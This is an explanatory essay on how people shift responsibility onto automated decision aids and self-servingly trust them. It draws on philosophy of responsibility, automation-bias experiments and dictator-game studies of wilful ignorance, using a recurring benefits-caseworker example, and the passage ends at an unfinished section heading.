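# Shifting responsibility onto automated decision aids, and self-serving belief in their competence

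## What it means to shift responsibility onto a decision aid

A decision aid is a system that gives a score, recommendation or prediction to a person who has to decide, or that makes the decision on that person's instruction. Hospitals use these systems to allocate scarce care, banks to judge loan applications, employers to sift candidates, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. People shift responsibility when they use another person or a machine to feel less responsible, or to look less responsible to others, for an outcome they could have controlled.

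A caseworker in a benefits office reviews a family's file. A computer system has compared the family's records with those of past claimants and given the file a fraud score of 82 out of 100. Office rules let her keep paying, stop the payments, or ask the family for documents first. She stops the payments. Six weeks later, her supervisor discovers that the family had declared everything. An employer had reported the same month's wages twice, and the payslips that proved it were in the file all along. When the supervisor asks for an explanation, the caseworker answers that the system gave the family an 82.

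Whether that answer is a reason or an excuse depends on several things that the word "responsibility" runs together.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the senses of "responsibility" with a story about a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and his employer has to pay for the lost lives and property. Rubel, Castro and Pham start from this story in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. On their account, a person is causally responsible for an outcome if something she did is a key part of the explanation of what happened. To be morally responsible, she must also have a role or duty that obliges her to look out for such outcomes, and she must have been capable of acting on reasons, which includes having access to the relevant facts. The caseworker meets all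 of these conditions, because her click stopped the money, getting such decisions right is her job, and she had access to the payslips.

The score is also part of the causal explanation, as is the employer's double report. But when someone is morally responsible, other people may fairly demand their reasons, and nobody can demand that of a number. Rubel and his co-authors give the example of an autopilot that brings a ship safely home. One might be impressed by it, but respect and admiration would be out of place.

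The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must be causally linked to the outcome, have been able to know and consider the consequences, and have been free to act otherwise. Someone who relied on a decision aid can make an excuse by denying any of these conditions. "The computer did it" denies the causal link, "I couldn't see how it got to a score of 82" denies the knowledge, and "we have to act on any score over 80" denies the freedom.

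Such a statement is sometimes true. If the software had cut off the payments before the caseworker opened the file, she would be right about where the decision was made and would not be shifting responsibility. The opposite error is also possible. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a support system restricts a human overseer's options too much, she can become a scapegoat, blamed for something she could not have prevented.

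Legal responsibility has its own rules. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that an AI system is not a legal person in American tort law, which governs compensation for private wrongs. It cannot be a defendant, bear fault or pay a victim, so a court has to trace the fault to people or companies. The amount each of them pays can be far out of proportion to their fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a victim who has lost $100,000 and was 1 percent to blame. Under comparative negligence the victim recovers $99,000, and under contributory negligence the victim recovers nothing. Where the law makes several defendants jointly and severally liable, the victim may collect the full $99,000 from one who was only 1 percent at fault. The captain's employer, who paid for a wreck despite not having been drinking, is in a similar position.

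How responsible the caseworker feels is a separate question. Felt responsibility is the decision-maker's own sense of being responsible, and researchers mostly measure it by asking. Faas and colleagues, for instance, had people rate their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Attributed blame is how responsible observers, victims or courts hold her, and researchers measure it by ratings or by punishment. She may feel little responsibility even though the family blames her, or feel responsible when everyone else blames the software company.

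Observers assign blame largely according to how much control they think a person had. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) gives the example of an employee who carries out a business strategy that later does harm, and who seems less blameworthy if he was strictly following orders than if he acted on his own. A person's feeling of responsibility and the blame others assign may both differ from the person's actual contribution, which is why *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats the three quantities in its title separately. A decision aid might therefore make a caseworker feel less responsible without reducing the blame she receives, so each effect needs its own evidence.

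### Displacement and diffusion

The best-known explanation of why a sense of responsibility gives way is the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. On this theory, people mostly keep to their moral standards because they expect to think badly of themselves if they don't. But this self-censure has to be activated, and people can avoid activating it without changing their standards. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) sets out eight ways this happens, including euphemism, playing down the harm and blaming the victim. Two of the eight obscure the person's own part in what happened.

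In displacement of responsibility, people attribute their actions to someone else's pressure or orders. The caseworker displaces responsibility when she thinks, "The department wants us to act on high scores." In diffusion of responsibility, each participant feels less responsible because the work is divided, a group makes the decision or many people act together. In the benefits office, a clerk imported the wage records, a company built the model, a policy team bought it and a supervisor countersigned the form. Each task looks harmless on its own. Diffusion differs from what philosophers call the "problem of many hands", which is the difficulty outsiders have in establishing who was responsible for what. Diffusion concerns what the participants themselves feel, and it can occur even where the records show exactly who did what.

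Conscientious officials can displace responsibility too. Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, observes that the best functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but no accountability for the effects of their actions. The caseworker may clear her queue every day, never skip a form, and still feel no responsibility for what happens to the families. Bandura also counts the passive voice without an agent among the tools of self-exoneration. The letter to a family might read "Payments have been suspended," which omits who suspended them.

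This theory is hard to apply to machines. Displacement, as Bandura describes it, works when a legitimate authority accepts responsibility for the consequences, and a score of 82 on a screen cannot do that. Writing about armed drones in *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, Bandura (2017) located the displacement in the human chain of command and held that machines cannot be responsible for what they do. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, gave the machine a larger role. She argued that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from the results of their actions. Users may come to see it as a legitimate authority, or treat it as another member of the group and shift responsibility onto it. She considered this last possibility likely but said it still needed research.

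So "the system gave them an 82" can shift responsibility onto the machine or onto the managers who told her to use it. Blaming the managers is ordinary displacement of responsibility, with the computer as an intermediary. On blaming the machine, an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* remarks that blaming a gun is plainly inappropriate, whereas blaming a computer is just plausible enough to be tempting. The computer is often the nearest cause of the harm, people readily attribute intentions to it, and it does work for which a person used to be responsible.

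Shifting can start higher up as well. Suppose the director of the benefits office wants to spend less, buys a scoring system that she knows will flag a great many families, describes it as neutral, and refers every complaint to it. Rubel and his co-authors call this "agency laundering", and their definition has five parts:

1. A person is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She gives another person, process or thing a causal part in it.
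3. She credits that other party with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so she obscures how far her own causal part extends.
5. As a result she fails to account properly for what happens.

In their model case, which involves no computer, a department chair who wants to abolish a subject appoints a committee of people she knows want the same, then tells protesters that the committee made the decision. The definition depends on what other people can find out, so the chair and the director don't have to deceive themselves.

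### Three reasons to follow the score

Suppose an auditor knows only that a caseworker stopped payments to a family with a score of 82. The caseworker may have done so because the score was good evidence. If eight in ten past files with similar scores proved fraudulent, a careful person would give the score a lot of weight. A score of 82 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean an 82 percent chance of fraud. Whether it does depends on how the builders designed the scale and whether anyone checked it against results. Deference means moving one's decision towards what an aid suggests, and it may be entirely justified.

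Or she may have followed the score because reading the payslips takes half an hour and she has forty files on her desk. Following an automated cue instead of checking other available information is called automation bias, a term from 1990s research on automated systems. It is a failure of diligence and need not involve any wish to escape blame.

The third possibility is that the score gives her cover. If she stops the payments and the family is honest, she can point to the 82, but if she keeps paying and the family turns out to be cheating, she has to explain her decision without the score to back her up.

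*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) separates the use of a recommendation as evidence from its use as cover. It models a decision-maker, such as a judge ruling on bail, who uses an algorithm's recommendation and may also suffer for departing from it. The same reasoning applies to a caseworker deciding whether to stop a family's benefits. Let *a* be the loss from stopping an honest family's payments, *b* the loss from paying a fraudulent one, and *p* the caseworker's estimate of the probability of fraud after taking the score into account. Stopping has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *a*, and paying has an expected loss of *p* × *b*, so she should stop only if *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If she alone also bears a penalty *k* when she pays against the recommendation and the family proves fraudulent, her threshold falls to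 *a*/(*a* + *b* + *k*).

If *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the caseworker stops payments when she thinks fraud is more than 75 percent likely. A penalty of *k* = 2 lowers that threshold to 50 percent. A caseworker who puts the chance of fraud at 60 percent would therefore keep paying a family in an office without the penalty and stop in an office with it, though her beliefs about the family are the same. Evidence changes *p*, her estimate of the chance of fraud, while cover changes the threshold. The auditor sees the stopped payments but not *p* or the threshold.

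McLaughlin and Spiess attribute *k* partly to the threat of blame through audits and backlash, and partly to loss aversion. A mistake may hurt more when people judge it against the recommended action, so a caseworker might avoid an override even if nobody would ever review it.

Following a decision aid does not prove that someone is using it as an excuse. To tell the reasons apart, one has to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. If the caseworker stops following the score when she learns that it is no better than chance, she was probably treating it as evidence. If she corrects the error as soon as the payslips appear on the first screen, the obstacle was the effort of finding them. If she follows a score she knows to be worthless, but stops when her manager promises that no override will count against her, she was most likely using it to protect herself from blame.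 People often have all of these reasons at once. What she tells her supervisor afterwards is limited evidence of why she followed the score, since she may have trusted it in good faith and used it as a defence only when the complaint arrived.

### Ambiguity, opacity and convenient beliefs

Suppose the caseworker's office praises staff who close files quickly. Stopping the payments closes a file, while asking for documents keeps it open for weeks. She wants to stop the payments, but she also wants to keep thinking of herself as fair. Economists call the features of a situation that let her do both "moral wiggle room", a term from experiments without machines. Two such features matter most when there is a decision aid.

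In the first version of the case, she knows everything about the score, including how the system computes it, how often it has been right and which records raised it. But the manual requires her to stop payments "where the indications of fraud are strong", and a score of 82 may or may not count as strong. A case is ambiguous when more than one reading of the facts, the instruction or the machine's ability is defensible, and here she can pick the reading that closes the file.

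In the other version, the manual is precise, and she is to stop payments only if the score rests on undeclared income. But the screen shows only an 82, because the vendor keeps the workings secret. This is opacity, and it can also be of her own making, as when there is a button marked "reasons" next to the number and she never presses it. Declining easily available information because it would make a preferred choice harder to justify is wilful ignorance. Bandura described it in high officials, who, he wrote, leave the obvious questions unasked so as not to find out what they do not want to know.

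A vague description of an aid's ability and a secret model call for different remedies. Replacing the word "strong" in the manual with a number would leave the model secret, and fully explaining the model would not make "strong" more precise. Still, when the workings are hidden, nobody in the office can easily verify how good the system is, so more than one opinion of its ability becomes defensible. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, argue that people can use this uncertainty to inflate their view of an AI's moral competence and so justify handing a decision over to it.

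A self-serving belief is one that a person holds more strongly because it justifies what she wants to do. A caseworker's high opinion of an automated system is not enough to show that her belief is self-serving, since she may have good grounds for it or may just be wrong. Better evidence would be that the belief changes when the motive changes but the information about the system stays the same. Suppose two groups of caseworkers read the same leaflet about the system's accuracy. Each caseworker in the first group must decide about a real family and can hand the decision to the system, while those in the second group only read about the case. If the first group rates the system as more accurate, the leaflet cannot explain the difference.

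Even then, people facing a real decision may read the leaflet more attentively, and this alone could change their ratings. The comparison is convincing to the extent that the two groups differ only in what they stand to gain from the belief.

### Scores, advice and delegation

The discussion so far has assumed that the system produces a number and a person does the rest. Cummings describes a range, from automation that only presents the relevant data to automation that leaves the operator out of the decision entirely. The available excuse depends on where a system falls in that range.

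A caseworker who sees only a score of 82 has to judge for herself what to do about it. With a recommendation such as "stop payments", she no longer has to make that judgment, and stopping becomes the default, so she has to override the recommendation to continue the payments. The difference between a score and a recommendation is small in practice. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people may read a high risk score as an implicit recommendation, as when a doctor takes it to mean that she should order a test.

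In full delegation, the system stops the payments itself, on the instruction of the principal, the person who delegated the task and switched the system on. According to the older Stanford entry, the illusion of having made the computer responsible is especially strong when a system both makes and acts on decisions without human oversight. But the principal still chose to use the system for this purpose and to keep using it. According to the entry, those in charge must accept responsibility for that choice, which they can also revoke.

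A system may be advisory in name only. If the screen offers "continue", "request documents" and "stop", but greys out the first two whenever the score is above 80, the office can still say that the system only advises and that a caseworker makes every decision. In those cases, though, the people who configured the screen have already made the decision about the family. Faas and colleagues, following earlier work on human oversight, call options that leave nothing to decide "pseudo-choices".

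## The 1990s and 2000s: blaming computers and following them

In the 1990s, philosophers and specialists in human-computer interaction began to ask whether people blame computers when something goes wrong. Largely separately, psychologists who worked on aviation began to ask whether people obey computers even when better information is on the screen in front of them. People can do one without the other. For example, a pilot can follow a false warning and blame only herself afterwards, and a clerk can ignore every recommendation and still blame "the system" for his backlog.

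### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published "Accountability in a Computerized Society", an essay on why people so rarely answer for harm done with computers. One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed or injured patients at six sites in the 1980s. According to Cummings, a technician could enter a wrong setting, correct it on the display so that everything looked right, and begin the treatment without knowing that the dose was lethal. The only warning was an ambiguous error code, "Malfunction 54".

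Nissenbaum started from philosophical accounts of blame, in which a person deserves blame for a harm if she helped cause it and was at fault, for instance through carelessness. She argued that computing makes both conditions hard to establish. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit her essay in light of machine learning and list the four barriers to accountability she described.

Computing makes the problem of "many hands" worse, because teams of designers, engineers, programmers and writers build most software, often out of separate modules. "Bugs" excuse developers because everyone knows that software contains errors, and if errors are unavoidable, even a lethal one looks like bad luck. "Ownership without liability" describes an industry that claims ownership rights over its programs but refuses responsibility for what they do. When people use the "computer as scapegoat", they talk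 about the machine as if it were a moral actor and stop asking who built or used it.

Of the four, using the computer as a scapegoat is the most readily available to users such as hospital technicians and loan officers. The excuses about bugs and ownership mainly protect the software industry.

Nissenbaum was concerned with more than blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among writers who treat accountability, meaning having to answer for something, as a crucial part of responsibility. On that view, a scapegoat does harm even when nobody was careless, because it ends the inquiry. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, records that the US Food and Drug Administration restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment after the accidents. The agency would have had no reason to do so if the inquiry had stopped at blaming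 the computer.

Her essay argued from cases and left open how many people sincerely blame computers. Someone who says "it's the computer's fault" may mean it literally or only as a figure of speech, as when people curse a car that won't start.

### Do people mean it?

In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students at a research university in California for an hour and a half each. The students considered two stories, one about a computer that gives a cancer patient too much radiation and another about a computer that rates job seekers and rejects a qualified one. Each story had three versions. In the first, no human took part. In the second, someone with little authority or expertise ran the computer (a hospital orderly, in the radiation story). In the third, someone with plenty of both oversaw it (the attending physician).

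Eighty-three percent of the students thought that computers can make decisions or have intentions. All of those who said that computers make decisions added that these differ from human decisions. Students who thought computers make decisions and students who didn't both described the computer as a machine that follows rules, but they disagreed about whether following rules counts as deciding. The 45 percent who said computers have intentions could not explain what they meant, even when the interviewers pressed them.

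On average, 21 percent of the students consistently blamed the computer itself for the error. The amount of human involvement in the story made no significant difference, but 21 percent of 29 students is only six people, so the study could hardly have detected one.

When the students blamed the computer, 96 percent of their reasons were that it had taken part in the events that led to the harm, while 80 percent of their reasons for blaming people were that someone had fallen short of a reasonable standard, for example through negligence. So the students who blamed the computer mostly meant that it was a cause, which is one of Nissenbaum's two conditions for blame, and hardly ever that it was at fault. Almost all the students who declined to blame it said that it was not the sort of thing one can blame.

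In 41 percent of cases, the students excused a person because he or she had deferred to an authority, whether out of habit, for lack of autonomy, or because the authority had more power or knowledge. Friedman and Millett did not report whose authority the students had in mind, but the students sometimes accepted deference as an excuse in stories where a complex computer system made the decision.

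Friedman and Millett concluded that designers should make clear to users which human is responsible for a computer's use. This is sensible advice, but their evidence is about how people blame others. The students judged strangers in made-up stories and had no part in the harm, so their answers don't show whether an orderly or a physician would feel less responsible because they had used the machine.

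Moon and Nass (1998), in *Are Computers Scapegoats*, studied how people who had themselves worked with a computer explained the result. Psychologists had long known that people show a self-serving bias in such explanations, taking credit for success and blaming something else for failure. Moon and Nass expected this bias to shrink when the computer seemed to have a personality like the user's. They assigned 80 participants to eight groups, which differed in whether the computer's apparent personality matched the participant's, how much control the participant had, and whether the outcome was good or bad.

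After a failure, participants whose computer had a personality similar to their own were less likely to blame it and more likely to blame themselves than participants with a dissimilar computer. After a success, they were more likely to credit the computer and less likely to credit themselves. This is hard to explain as an estimate of what the computer contributed, since similarity in personality has no bearing on who caused a failure. How much people blamed a computer depended partly on how they related to it socially.

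Participants who had more control also assigned themselves more of the responsibility, for both good and bad outcomes. A drop in felt responsibility is therefore weak evidence that people are making excuses unless the study holds their actual control constant.

### Errors of omission and commission

While these researchers studied blame, Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and their colleagues studied what people do when an automated aid is wrong. They distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not signal it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's instruction without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it. Mosier and Skitka called the tendency behind both errors automation bias.

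In the late 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka described five experiments on these errors in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. In the first, 80 students each sat at a screen with four panels. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another whenever a gauge drifted into a red zone. For half the students, the fourth panel showed messages from an automated monitoring aid, which reported these events and indicated what to press. The other half did the same tasks without the aid. Every student faced 100 events over eight flights of just over eight minutes each.

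The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could make mistakes, but that the map and the gauges were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction on six others. The sensible policy was therefore to check the gauge whenever the aid gave an instruction, and to monitor the gauges in between.

Most students did not do this consistently. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students who had the aid missed 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 for those who had never had one. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Cummings, citing this research, writes that 39 of 40 participants made errors of commission and that they "almost always followed incorrect automated directives". But the 39 includes everyone who made the error at least once. In Skitka's data, about a quarter of the students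 obeyed two or fewer of the wrong instructions, and a little under a quarter obeyed all six.

The students with the aid nevertheless did better overall. On average, they responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and the others to 83.68, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. It was reasonable to rely on the aid and attend to other things, since students lost less accuracy on the rare occasions when it failed than they gained the rest of the time.

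Skitka took the difference in missed events as proof that automation creates its own kind of error rather than merely revealing general carelessness. The comparison does count against general carelessness, since both groups faced the same events. But no group got its prompts from a fallible human colleague, so we can't tell from the experiment whether automation is special. People might stop watching the gauges whenever anyone offers to watch for them.

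The students underrated the aid, so overrating it does not explain why they relied on it either. They guessed that it announced about 81 percent of events and gave correct instructions about 82 percent of the time, but the true figure for both was 94 percent. Those who thought it gave more bad instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. (Skitka states the reverse at one point in her discussion, but the correlations she reports are negative.) People who treat an aid as evidence behave this way, relying on it less when they believe it less.

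One finding does seem to suggest that the students used the aid as an excuse. After the flights, Skitka asked them whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. The more strongly they agreed, the more errors they had made, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But in a task like this, responsibility for a gauge most naturally means the job of watching it. A student who agreed may have meant only that she left the watching to the aid, with no thought of who would take the blame for a mistake. Because she was answering after the flights, she may also have been looking for a way to describe a mediocre performance.

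### What reduced the errors

Most of the obvious remedies failed. In Skitka's second experiment, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew as pilot and co-pilot, with the co-pilot also solving multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors as the students who flew alone. Adding "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must check each one. Students whose training explained the two errors and how people come to make them obeyed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but this training did not reduce omissions.

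Cummings later suggested that designers involve as few people as possible in a decision, because people in groups make less effort and feel less responsible. In Skitka's task, pairs did no better or worse than people working alone. Two people should catch more than one, so perhaps some loafing cancelled the benefit, but the experiment gives no direct evidence of this.

In three further experiments, Skitka tested why people obey wrong instructions from a computer. They might overlook the contrary information, or see it but give it too little weight because it doesn't come from a computer. The experiments used written scenarios that clearly showed both the computer's advice and the contrary information. In one, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing.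 The 70 students in this experiment learned how reliable each source was and made 18 choices as the reliability figures and the distance to the nearest airport changed.

On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Students went with whichever source was more reliable. The averages in the two other scenarios, about a nuclear reactor and a car with engine trouble, were also close to zero. Skitka concluded that errors of commission in the flight task came from a failure to check the gauges, since people weighed the readings fairly once they could see them.

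In the car and reactor scenarios, students also tended to favour acting over doing nothing, whichever source recommended it. In the reactor scenario, they tended to follow the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and the gauges when those indicated one (−0.38). The aid in the flight task usually told people to act, so some of the obedience there may have been a preference for action.

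All of these choices were hypothetical. The students knew the exact reliability of both sources and could take their time working out the right answer, which operators can seldom do.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used the simulated flight task to test the effects of accountability by requiring some participants to justify their performance. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for narrower matters, such as speed of response, did not have this effect. Cummings reports that the accountable participants also did better on the task as a whole. The researchers attributed omissions to lapses in vigilance, and commissions to a mixture of overlooked information and a belief that the aid's judgment was superior. Belief in the aid's superiority therefore plays a larger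 part in their explanation than in Skitka's scenario experiments.

Professional pilots responded differently. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights, telling some of them that they were accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the main test showed no significant effect, and it may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable. Still, it makes sense that the pilots' own sense of accountability mattered more than what the experimenters told them, since pilots already answer to their airline and regulator.

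Another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat search, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but only among students who were not held accountable.

The flight task gave people no chance to use the aid as cover when they had to explain their decisions. Everyone knew that the gauges were always accurate, so "the aid told me to" was a poor answer, and the best way to prepare for questions was to check the gauges. Accountability could have the opposite effect in an office where the score is the accepted standard and nobody trusts a clerk's own reading of the file. Clerks who expected to explain their decisions might follow the score more closely, because that is the answer others would accept.

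### An explanation from attention

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in the journal *Human Factors*, together with an older literature on complacency, the habit of watching reliable automation too little. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

Their explanation is roughly that an operator with several tasks has to divide her attention, so when a reliable aid handles one of them, she checks its raw data less often. Usually nothing goes wrong, so she never learns that she is checking too little, and she checks even less. When the aid does fail, the evidence is on the screen, but she doesn't look at it or looks without taking it in. Complacency appears mainly when people juggle several tasks, and it is much weaker when monitoring the automation is their only job. Parasuraman and Manzey found these failures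 in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that practice alone does not eliminate them.

The attention explanation does not require a moral motive. The students with the joystick harmed nobody when they missed a gauge, had nobody's blame to avoid and gained nothing by obeying a wrong instruction, yet they made the errors. Attention could equally explain why a caseworker with forty files never opens the payslips.

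One of Skitka's results fits poorly with the idea that the students with the aid moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. If they had, they should have become better at steering, but they did not improve significantly. They didn't find the task any easier either. Perhaps more attention doesn't improve this kind of steering, or reading the aid's messages used up the attention they had saved.

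European legislators later wrote automation bias into law, and experimenters tested when people take advice from algorithms on quite different tasks. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looks for the causes of the bias in organisations and technical design as well as in users. Researchers also still run experiments in the old style. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines how an imperfect aid's errors affect trust and reliance when people have to keep simulated drones from colliding.

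### The interface as a moral buffer

With the term "moral buffer", Cummings expressed a worry about a person who knows that her action may kill but feels less responsible because a computer stands between her and the victim. Parasuraman and Manzey, by contrast, described a person who fails to notice something. Cummings distinguished the buffer from Bandura's moral disengagement. The buffer is an artefact or procedure, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, through which disengagement can occur.

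The idea has two parts, which she supported with different evidence. The first is distance, for which she drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. In these, an experimenter told people to give electric shocks to a "learner", who was really an actor. When the learner was in sight, 70 percent refused to go on, but when he was elsewhere and out of contact, only 35 percent did. She also cited the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who held that soldiers resist killing much less as the range increases, and that screens and thermal sights create emotional distance. She feared that weapons that operators can launch from 1,000 miles away and redirect in flight would combine physical and emotional distance.

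The other part is the authority that people give the computer. Pilots already ask about their flight computer "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?", as if it had a mind of its own. Cummings thought that people might therefore let the computer make the decision as well as blame it for the outcome. Her clearest example was APACHE, a system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment of a gravely ill patient would be futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation. But because it had a good record and the staff were overworked, its output could become the default, and a doctor could then tell herself that the computer had decided to turn off the life support.

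Milgram's figures are good evidence about distance but little evidence about computers that give advice, because in his experiments the authority was a man and no machine recommended anything. Cummings presented APACHE as a possible example and offered no data on what doctors feel when they follow it. She based her claim that people hold computers responsible on Friedman and Millett's interviews, in which about six students did so, mostly meaning that the computer was a cause.

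Her military cases fit the attention account at least as well. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was descending towards them when it was climbing. Their display did not show how fast a target's altitude was changing, so they had to work that out in their heads or on paper during a battle. Patriot missile crews in Iraq, who shot down a British and an American aircraft, had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. It is hard to tell whether operators under such pressure gave up their responsibility or were never able to exercise it.

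Showing people the contrary evidence next to the recommendation would test the two explanations against each other, since someone who uses the aid as a buffer may follow the recommendation even after seeing the evidence. Skitka's scenarios came closest to such a test, and the bias towards the computer disappeared in them. But her students had no reason to want the computer to be right, and a buffer is useful only to someone who wants to do what the computer recommends.

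### Nothing to gain

None of these studies gave people a selfish reason to follow the machine. In the flight task, students who wanted to do well, please the experimenter or avoid embarrassment had to read the gauges correctly. Some were held accountable and so had a reason to fear blame, but the aid could not protect them from it. Friedman and Millett's students had no stake in the stories they judged. Moon and Nass came closest, since their participants had a self-image to protect, but those participants assigned blame after the outcome was known. The studies left open whether people behave worse when they expect to be able to blame a computer later.

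To answer that question, an experimenter has to make the wrong choice tempting. Suppose that pressing a button in the flight task earned the student a dollar and cost a stranger five. An aid tells half of the students to press it, while a gauge in plain view shows that the instruction is wrong. The other half have the same button, gauge and payoffs but get no instruction. If the first group presses more often, it is probably not because they missed the gauge or honestly trusted the aid. The experimenter can then ask both groups how responsible they feel for the stranger's loss.

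## 2007 to 2016: how people excuse selfish choices without machines

By then, behavioural economists had begun to run experiments that included that kind of temptation. Between 2007 and 2016 they developed most of the designs that later researchers adapted to AI, though none of these experiments involved a decision aid. Participants divided real money and used a number they had not looked at, a lottery or another person as an excuse for choosing selfishly.

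Most of these experiments are versions of the dictator game, in which one participant, the "dictator", decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous recipient, who has no say. People who cared only about money would keep everything. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, cites a review in which 36 percent of dictators gave nothing and the rest gave something. Many economists took this as evidence that people want fair outcomes, but perhaps people mostly want to avoid looking unfair. Excuses help to distinguish these motives because they change how a choice looks without changing what the recipient gets.

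### Choosing not to look

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, simplified the dictator game to two options and gave it two possible sets of payoffs.

| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets, if interests conflict | Recipient gets, if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the open version, every dictator played the game with conflicting interests and could see all the amounts. Choosing B over A cost the dictator $1 and gave the recipient $4 more. Seventy-four percent of dictators chose B.

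In the hidden version, dictators saw their own payoffs but not the recipient's. They knew a coin flip had determined whether their interests conflicted with the recipient's, and they could find out for free by clicking a button. Forty-four percent chose without clicking. When interests did conflict, 63 percent of dictators took the $6, compared with 26 percent in the open version.

A dictator who has decided not to look can easily defend choosing option A, because the recipient gets an average of $3 from either option and B pays the dictator a dollar less. Not looking is harder to defend. A dictator who clicks, and then picks whichever option pays the recipient $5, earns $5.50 on average. One who doesn't click and takes A earns $6, while the recipient averages $3. Clicking therefore costs the dictator 50 cents on average and gains the recipient $2. Three-quarters of the dictators in the open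 version accepted the same one-to-four rate. If they did so because they cared about the recipient's money, most dictators in the hidden version should have clicked as well.

Of the dictators whose interests conflicted with the recipient's, everyone who didn't look chose A, while three-quarters of those who looked chose B. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly in the open game mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

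*Exploiting moral wiggle room* also tested two other ways of weakening the link between a choice and its result. One created diffusion of responsibility by having two dictators choose at the same time, with the recipient getting the low amount only if both picked the selfish option. Either dictator could guarantee a fair result alone, and either could tell herself that the other probably would. Both became much more likely to choose selfishly, according to *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper. The other treatment gave dictators plausible deniability, because chance sometimes made the choice for them and the recipient could not tell whether a bad result came from the dictator or from chance. The paper reports significantly less generosity in these treatments than in the open game.

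Plausible deniability gives a dictator an excuse to offer the recipient but not herself, since she knows she made the selfish choice. Not looking at the recipient's payoff can also help her excuse the choice to herself.

Larson and Capra (2009), whose comment is also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested some more ordinary explanations for leaving the button unclicked. Clicking takes effort and delays the payment. People also tend to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, so leaving a button alone may feel innocent. Larson and Capra replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the recipient's payoffs and one that did not. Both choices required the dictator to act and took the same effort and time. Dictators took their pay from envelopes, so that even the experimenters did not know who had chosen what.

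Larson and Capra's experiment found the same pattern. Twenty-two percent of dictators chose selfishly in the open version, compared with 78 percent of those with conflicting interests in the hidden version, and 53 percent opened the folder that contained no information. These figures are rough because the experiment had only 54 students, half of them recipients. Among the few dictators who looked and found a conflict, 60 percent took the $6 anyway, compared with 25 percent in the original study, though the difference was not statistically significant. Larson and Capra suggested that these dictators may have felt less guilty because the recipients could not be sure that they had looked.

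Later studies found similar rates with far more people. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 of them and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45 percent, chose without learning the consequences. The rate ranged from 16 to 73 percent, so the average is a poor predictor of what people will do in any particular setting. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Ignorance by choice*, analysed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Neuroscience News reported that people who could remain ignorant were 15.6 percentage points less likely to be generous than people who were told the consequences.

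### Excuse or inattention?

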